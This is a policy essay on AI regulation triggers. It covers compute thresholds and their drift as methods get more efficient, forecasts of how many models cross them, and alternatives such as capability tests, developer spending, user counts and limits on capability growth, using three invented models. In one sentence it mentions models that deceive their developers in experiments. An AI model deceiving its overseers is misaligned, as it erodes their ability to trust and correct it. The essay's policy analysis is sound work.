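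They say compute rules would become useless if developers stopped enlarging their base models and instead improved them through further training that used little compute, because ability would rise while the compute total hardly moved. They saw no sign of this, but OpenAI's early reasoning models, which gained a great deal from a little extra training on an existing base, look quite like it. Reasoning training has since grown so much that it shows up in the totals. The problem was real for perhaps a year, and another method that needs similarly little compute could bring it back.

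Other studies in the collection deal with models that a compute threshold can't identify. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* considers risks that come from wide use, such as a bias repeated across millions of decisions, whether or not the model is near the frontier. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a weighted score from several benchmarks, updated every six months. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) would reserve the most expensive safety tests for models that have passed an ability threshold or that companies intend for high-risk uses. All three proposals still allow compute to serve as an early warning, since none of their measures is available before training.

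### How a fixed line drifts

A fixed line corresponds to more ability every year, because developers need less and less compute to reach a given level. If the compute needed falls by a factor g each year, an ability that takes C FLOP today will take

C / g^t

after t years. With g at 3, an ability that would have taken 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 takes 10^26/27, or about 4 × 10^24, in late 2026. That is below even the European line.

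Threefold is a convenient round number, and published estimates of efficiency gains vary widely around it. The table starts from the same ability, which would have taken 10^26 FLOP to reach in late 2023.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed in late 2026 (FLOP) | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, pre-training only | 1.57× | 2.6 × 10^25 | 5.1 years |
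| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 years |
| Round assumption | 3× | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| Anson Ho's 2026 estimate, including post-training | 10× | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 year |

The last row is the newest estimate that counts post-training, as the laws do. Ho's interval of 2 to 50 puts the answer anywhere between 1.3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^20, a range so wide that it barely constrains the answer. There is also some reason to doubt that the central figure holds over three years. It implies that by early 2026 a developer could match GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to train one billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens. A model that small might match GPT-4 at school mathematics, but it is unlikely to hold all of GPT-4's knowledge. A two- or threefold gain a year seems a safer estimate for general ability, with faster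 gains for particular skills.

Even by slow estimates of algorithmic progress, the state laws' compute threshold has lost much of its original meaning. If efficiency improves by a factor of 2.1 a year, the California and New York laws don't cover a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026, even though it matches one trained with 10^26 when Biden signed his order.

How a compute threshold should change over time depends on its purpose. Lawmakers who want to cover every model above a fixed level of ability have to lower it as methods improve, while those who want to see new abilities when they first appear have to raise it as the largest training runs grow. Starting from 10^26 operations in late 2023, a threshold that falls threefold a year reaches about 4 × 10^24 after three years, and one that rises 4.5-fold a year reaches about 9 × 10^27. These are more than 2,000 times apart, so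 no single threshold can serve both purposes for long.

Most defenders of compute thresholds now want them to rise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as a standard meant to rise over time so that it covers only a few systems. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower one would cover hundreds of old models. They also expect society to adapt, for instance by using AI for defence, so that a capability that was once alarming is less so by the time small developers have it.

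Companies can repair software flaws while only a few organisations have the strongest tools, but a defence against a pathogen may take many years to build. A recital in the EU AI Act calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of ability and risk, which suggests a fixed level of ability. The Act, however, defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the Commission will have to choose between a fixed and a relative standard.

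### How many models cross the line

Another reason to raise the threshold is to limit officials' workload, since each model above it creates work for them and the number of models is growing quickly.

Kumar and Manning (2025) made the most detailed forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 40 per cent of it would go to training released models, falling to 30 per cent from 2027. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest used roughly nine-tenths of training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times to get a range of totals for each year.

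| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% interval) | Above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The counts so far are consistent with the lower half of these ranges. Epoch AI's list has 33 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26, but it stops in mid-2025, so it can't be used to test the forecast for 2026. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026, which is close to Kumar and Manning's 24. The agreement is weak confirmation because both groups extrapolated from the same Epoch AI database.

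Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the record for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside their 90 per cent intervals. This is a mild test, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. The forecast has another bias in the opposite direction, since the database covers only models that are well known, expensive or widely used. Erben and colleagues made their own projection for 10^25, with intervals that ran from 25 to 2,007 models over dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Officials can expect growth, but that range is too wide to plan staffing around.

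The number of regulated models may also differ from the forecast. The EU has no authority over a model that its developer offers only in China, and it's unclear whether a video generator counts as general-purpose AI. But a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may add a new one to the total.

As a way to keep the workload steady, Kumar and Manning examined "frontier-connected thresholds", which cover any new model whose training compute is within a given factor of the largest run to date. If the factor is ten and the largest run is Grok 4's, estimated at 5 × 10^26, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. A later run of 2 × 10^27 would raise the threshold for subsequent models to 2 × 10^26.

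If the threshold moves with the largest training run, the median forecast is that it will capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90 per cent intervals that span 6 to 35. The number stays level because the threshold rises as the largest run grows. It also happens to fall within the range of 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues want regulators to examine. A narrower band, which includes only models within a factor of about three of the largest run, gives 6 to 8 a year.

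Erben and colleagues warn that a moving line would make it harder for developers to plan, and that a leading laboratory could influence the line through what it chooses to disclose. The line would also depend heavily on one training run, often the one outsiders know least about. If outsiders have guessed correctly that Claude Mythos used about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, a line set at a tenth of that would be about 10^26 FLOP, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below it. A moving line would also cover about 15 models a year regardless of how many are dangerous.

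### Mistakes in both directions

The best evidence comes from actual models, and compute triggers do pick out some of the important ones. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability worried officials more than any earlier model's. If the guess about its size is correct, it was far above every legal compute threshold, so officials relying on compute alone would have known to look at it.

Compute thresholds also capture some models that there is little reason to include. Epoch AI's list includes Inflection-2, at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and the original GPT-4, both from 2023. Epoch AI used their test scores as part of its criteria for identifying other models over the European threshold, but by late 2026 many smaller models score higher. The list also includes the video generators Sora and Veo 2, whose compute is a poor guide to whether they could help anyone attack a network. These mistakes do fairly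 little harm, because a developer in the EU can contest the classification.

Ranking one company's models by training compute can also put them in the wrong order of capability. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the later and stronger product. In 2024, Transformer proposed catching the next generation of models with a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people then expected GPT-5 to use. GPT-5 might well have fallen below that threshold.

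Missing a strong model is the more worrying mistake, because nobody is obliged to look at a model below the threshold. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, judging from their small size. Yet o4-mini could solve some of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard maths benchmark. Some Claude models from 2026 were at or near the frontier but fell below the higher American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. These examples don't show that the models were dangerous, but a filter for the most capable models should have included them.

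Some of these omissions matter less than they seem to, because compute triggers are better at picking out important developers than important models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both trained larger models, so officials already have a reason to deal with them. In California and New York, a large developer does not have to produce a release report for a small, capable model. The state still knows about the developer, though, and requires it to publish a description of how it manages catastrophic risk.

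DeepSeek is a harder case for compute triggers. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) gives R1 as an example of the Chinese open-weight models that were closing the gap with American frontier models released only months before. But none of the 33 models that Epoch AI placed above 10^25 came from DeepSeek, so a threshold at that level would have missed all of the company's models. The European Commission, unlike California and New York, could have designated R1 individually, but by the time an official noticed the model, anyone could have downloaded it.

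## What could trigger the rules instead of compute?

A law needs a trigger other than training compute to cover a model like R1 from the day of its release. Lawmakers could base the trigger on what the model can do in tests, how large its developer is, how many people use it, or how fast the developer's models are improving. They could also keep compute as a first filter and use another measure to decide which models face serious obligations.

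A trigger only determines who has to comply. Lawmakers choose the duties separately and could attach the same duty, such as waiting for official approval, to any of these triggers.

| Trigger | What it measures | When the answer is known | Who can check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested capability | What the model does in tests | During or after training | The developer, or outsiders with access | Tests miss rare or unexpected abilities |
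| Company size or spending | Resources behind all of a developer's work | Before training, from budgets and accounts | Auditors | Leaves out strong models from small companies |
| Reach | How many people or businesses use the model | After release | The developer; outsiders only roughly | Leaves out dangerous models with few users |
| Growth rate | How fast abilities improve | After at least two comparable tests | Anyone who can repeat both tests | An error in either test distorts the rate |
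| Compute, then a test | Likely candidates first, then ability | An estimate before training, the result after | Cloud companies, then testers | Nobody has to test a strong model below the line |

### Testing the model

A capability threshold comes closest to what regulators worry about. A law could, for example, impose extra duties on any model that completes at least a fifth of the attacks in a set of simulated computer networks. The voluntary scheme in the June 2026 executive order already uses a test of cyber ability.

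Capability test results come late because evaluators need a model to test. Developers can test saved versions partway through training, but a half-trained model may lack abilities that the finished one has, and post-training adds more. By the time evaluators have a reliable result, someone could already steal the model's parameters, and the developer's staff may be using the model for research.

Evaluators can also miss an ability altogether, because nobody can test for every danger or try every prompt and tool. Rare successes are especially expensive to rule out. If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, its true success rate p could still be as high as the value that solves

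(1 − p)^n = 0.05

at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, which is roughly 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, evaluators therefore need about 3,000 attempts without a single success. That covers one kind of attack on one version of the model.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look. They offer no evidence that developers have avoided tests for this reason, but the worry is reasonable, and negligence law creates a similar incentive. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by requiring tests from every company above some size. The law would then cover those companies whether or not they found a dangerous ability, and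 a bad result would change what they must do next.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think researchers understand dangerous properties too poorly for a statute to name them. Their argument is convincing for deception, since researchers still dispute whether models that deceive their developers in experiments would do so in ordinary use. It is much less convincing for hacking, because testers can check whether an exploit gives an attacker control of a system.

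Even a good test needs a published pass mark. In August 2026, senators asked the administration for the process and standards it uses to decide that a model is risky enough to restrict, and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Commerce had restricted Fable 5 two months earlier without publishing any such standard.

### Regulating the company

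Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the developer. In their sample wording, a company is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on research and development aimed at broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is just an illustration, and that a law could count only spending on computing.

Part of their case is that compute gets harder to count as training changes. They ask whether a developer should count a failed run twice after restarting it from a saved copy, and what "training" means for a model that keeps learning while customers use it. They also imagine a covered model discovering a more efficient network design, which the developer uses to train a successor below the compute line. The law would then have to specify whether the successor is also covered. Each state could answer differently, so the same model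 might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

Their stronger argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might lose a valuable, poorly guarded algorithm to a foreign government, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold, and get results that a single large model couldn't match. A law that applies only to models above a threshold can miss all of these dangers, whereas a law that covers the company can address how it protects its secrets and oversees its staff.

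Ball and Ramakrishnan also take a precedent from banking. American law regulates drugs mostly product by product, because a drug takes years to develop and doesn't usually become riskier after it ships. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI service resembles a bank's product, since its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep finding new weaknesses.

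A developer's spending is comparable to a bank's total assets, but it has the same weakness that Silicon Valley Bank's failure exposed. Spending shows what a developer can afford to build, but neither measure shows how carefully the company works.

Spending is also hard to define. Suppose a developer buys $3 billion of chips and expects to use them for five years. If the law counts cash spent, the developer crosses the $1 billion threshold this year. If the law spreads the cost over those five years, the chips count as $600 million a year, and the developer stays under the threshold unless its other research costs make up the difference.

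Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need less updating than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. The leading companies have stayed fairly constant, but their budgets haven't. Anthropic was already one of the leading developers in 2023, yet its computing costs that year were less than half the proposed threshold. In 2026, its costs for a single quarter were almost ten times the threshold. Even if much of that paid for serving customers, a fixed dollar threshold becomes outdated just as a fixed compute threshold does.

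Revenue is easier to check than research spending, but a revenue threshold leaves out a laboratory that spends billions of dollars from investors before it sells anything. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from earlier in 2026, unlike the state laws, limited the whole category of frontier developers to companies with more than $50 million in revenue.

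Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with that, since banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and a developer near the frontier would find it hard to hide. Another objection is that if dangerous abilities become cheap, small companies will build models that can help people make weapons, and a law that covers only big spenders won't apply to them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good solution to this and suggest spending heavily on protecting critical infrastructure.

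### Choosing a trigger to fit the purpose

After Governor Newsom vetoed California's first AI safety bill, he asked a group of academics for a policy framework. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) three weeks before the Carnegie paper. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary tools and want lawmakers to choose each one to suit the policy's purpose. They mention training compute and numbers of users as possible measures. They also want a way to replace the measure itself, not just update the number, when it stops working.

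This is hard to reconcile with making the company the main trigger for everything. Company size is a sensible test if the purpose is to make developers guard their secrets, but a company's budget is a poor substitute for testing the model when the purpose is to find models that can break into networks. Bommasani and colleagues' own list of frontier models in March 2025 shows how much a size test can miss. It includes Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1 alongside Grok-3, and QwQ-32B has less than half as many parameters as Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which was already below the European compute threshold.

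A trigger based on the number of users suits harms that grow with exposure, such as an outage that stops thousands of businesses at once. The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The AI Act lets the Commission consider a model's reach when deciding whether to classify it as a systemic risk. It presumes a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

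A developer knows how many users a model has only after release, and outsiders know less. One business customer may put the model into an app with millions of users, and nobody can count the people running a downloaded copy. User numbers are also a particularly bad guide to misuse. When Claude Mythos Preview was the model that most worried security officials, Anthropic had given it to only a limited group of organisations. A rule based on user numbers would have covered an ordinary, widely used chatbot but not Mythos Preview.

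### Limiting how fast abilities grow

The newest idea in Congress is to regulate the pace of improvement. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, require a set level of human oversight and make companies state and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. The wording comes from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, which concludes that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

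A growth limit deals with a problem that no fixed threshold addresses, which is that society may need time to prepare between one generation of models and the next. But CAISI would have to measure the growth. One way is to use METR's 50 per cent time horizon. If a developer's model has a horizon of h₁ and its successor, Δt months later, has a horizon of h₂, the doubling time is

T = Δt × ln 2 / ln(h₂/h₁)

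Suppose the two models come four months apart and score 12 hours and 24 hours. The horizon has doubled once, so T is four months. Now suppose each score could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, which is optimistic given the width of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6. The true ratio of the horizons could then be anything from one half to eight. The second model might be worse than the first, or the horizon might be doubling every 40 days. A regulator could not fairly punish or clear a company on that evidence.

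METR's estimate of the industry's doubling time got shorter when METR expanded its task set, so a company could also break a growth limit because the evaluator changed the test. Growth is fastest among developers who are catching up. A start-up whose model goes from one-minute to 16-minute tasks in eight months has a doubling time of two months, even though the model may be harmless.

Limits on inputs are easier to enforce because officials can count chips and computing time. They are also easier to get around, since a developer can keep improving its models through more efficient methods without using more compute.

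Better measurement probably has to come first. A separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and build their successors by themselves. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development.

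### Compute as the first filter

The EU's AI Act considers both compute and capability. Passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which is the legal standard. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold, so officials can correct mistakes in either direction. California and New York have no such procedure.

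The correction works better for models above the compute threshold, because their developers must notify the Commission and have a strong incentive to argue for an exemption. A small developer with an unexpectedly strong model has no duty to notify anyone, so the Commission has to learn about the model from its scientific panel or the news before it can act.

The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, combines compute with company size. Its sponsors emphasised spending, but compute comes first, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the LessWrong forum. The bill's first threshold is 10^26 operations, followed by $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. The spending threshold averages about $333 million a year, a third of the figure in the Carnegie paper.

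This design limits the number of companies with heavy duties, but it can't cover a strong model that the compute test misses, because each further condition can only exclude models.

### The bills of late 2026

By December Congress had three serious proposals. Hashim and colleagues find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations of advanced models, let the government block a dangerous model, and leave stronger state laws in place. The bills differ mainly in who tests the models and what happens after the tests.

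Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as manufacturers must for a new high-risk medical device. Hashim and colleagues see this as putting the Trump administration's informal practice into law. But a rule triggered by release comes too late to prevent harm that happens while only the developer's staff are using the model.

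The SAFE AI Act would go further. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds civil penalties and calls the plan "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. It is the only one of the three with backing from both parties, since Maloy is a Utah Republican.

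Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined, sets no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it relies on independent verification organisations to examine developers. According to Fathom, a group that supports the bill, the July version would have the government license several competing verifiers, hold them all to one standard (adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk) and revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. Verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress.

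When verifiers compete for business, a developer that can pick its own has reason to prefer a lenient one. Banks had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when they chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later failed. The threat of a verifier losing its licence helps only if somebody notices its bad work, which may be too late for a rare and catastrophic failure. A policy director at the trade group NetChoice also warned that audits in the bill's forerunner could expose companies' trade secrets, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

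Government testing avoids the conflict of interest but needs enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which analyses an earlier proposal, argues that mandatory testing is effective only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with new releases. It also suggests that with about five frontier laboratories, the government might test faster and more independently than a new private industry could. That seems right for five companies, but testing would be much harder for the dozens of models whose compute is forecast to exceed 10^26 by the end of 2027.

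Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, they would grow about 18-fold in those 18 months. Some outside checking may begin sooner without action by Congress, because the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

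### Three invented models

The triggers are easiest to compare on the same models. Atlas is large but ordinary in ability, because its developer spent much of the compute on covering fifty languages. Wren is small but very good at hacking, after heavy training on security problems. Harbour is a mid-sized model from one of the world's biggest technology companies.

| | Atlas | Wren | Harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
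| Training compute (FLOP) | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Developer's yearly spending on AI research | $400 million | $90 million | $12 billion |
| Monthly users | 2 million | 50,000 | 200 million |
| Simulated attacks completed | 1% | 30% | 8% |
| Time horizon, compared with the developer's previous model | 2 to 3 hours in 12 months | 1 to 16 hours in 8 months | 10 to 20 hours in 6 months |
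| Doubling time | 20.5 months | 2 months | 6 months |

The table below applies one plausible version of each rule. The models and the numerical limits are invented, except for the compute thresholds, the Carnegie paper's $1 billion, and the 45 million users taken from European platform law.

| Rule | Atlas | Wren | Harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
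| Completes at least 20% of simulated attacks | Not covered | Covered, if anyone tests it | Not covered |
| Developer spends over $1 billion a year | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| At least 45 million monthly users | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Horizon doubles in under 4 months | Not covered | Covered, if anyone tests both versions | Not covered |
| More than 10^25 FLOP, then the attack test | Tested, no further duties | Never tested | Tested, no further duties |

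The compute line covers only Atlas, the least dangerous of the three. The rules on spending and users cover only Harbour, which is reasonable if the aim is to oversee an important company or a widely used product. The capability and growth rules cover Wren only if somebody tests it, and its small developer doesn't have to do so unless the law requires it.

The combined rule does worst on these models. It makes two developers pay for tests that find nothing alarming and exempts Wren, the model that would have failed. Lowering the filter to 5 × 10^24 FLOP would bring Wren in, along with many harmless models. The filter is still useful, because most small models are not like Wren and a regulator with a limited budget has to choose which models to test first.

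A quick screen could fill much of the gap, because it takes far fewer attempts to identify a model that often succeeds at an attack than to show that a model almost never does. Wren completes 30 per cent of the simulated attacks, so if the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails ten in a row is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. CAISI could run ten attempts on any model it can buy access to or download, whatever its size and without the developer's help, and save the full evaluation for models that succeed. The screen would miss a model that needs special tools or prompting to do well. It would also usually come after release, and if Wren's parameters were already public, officials could only warn the people who defend the networks it can attack.
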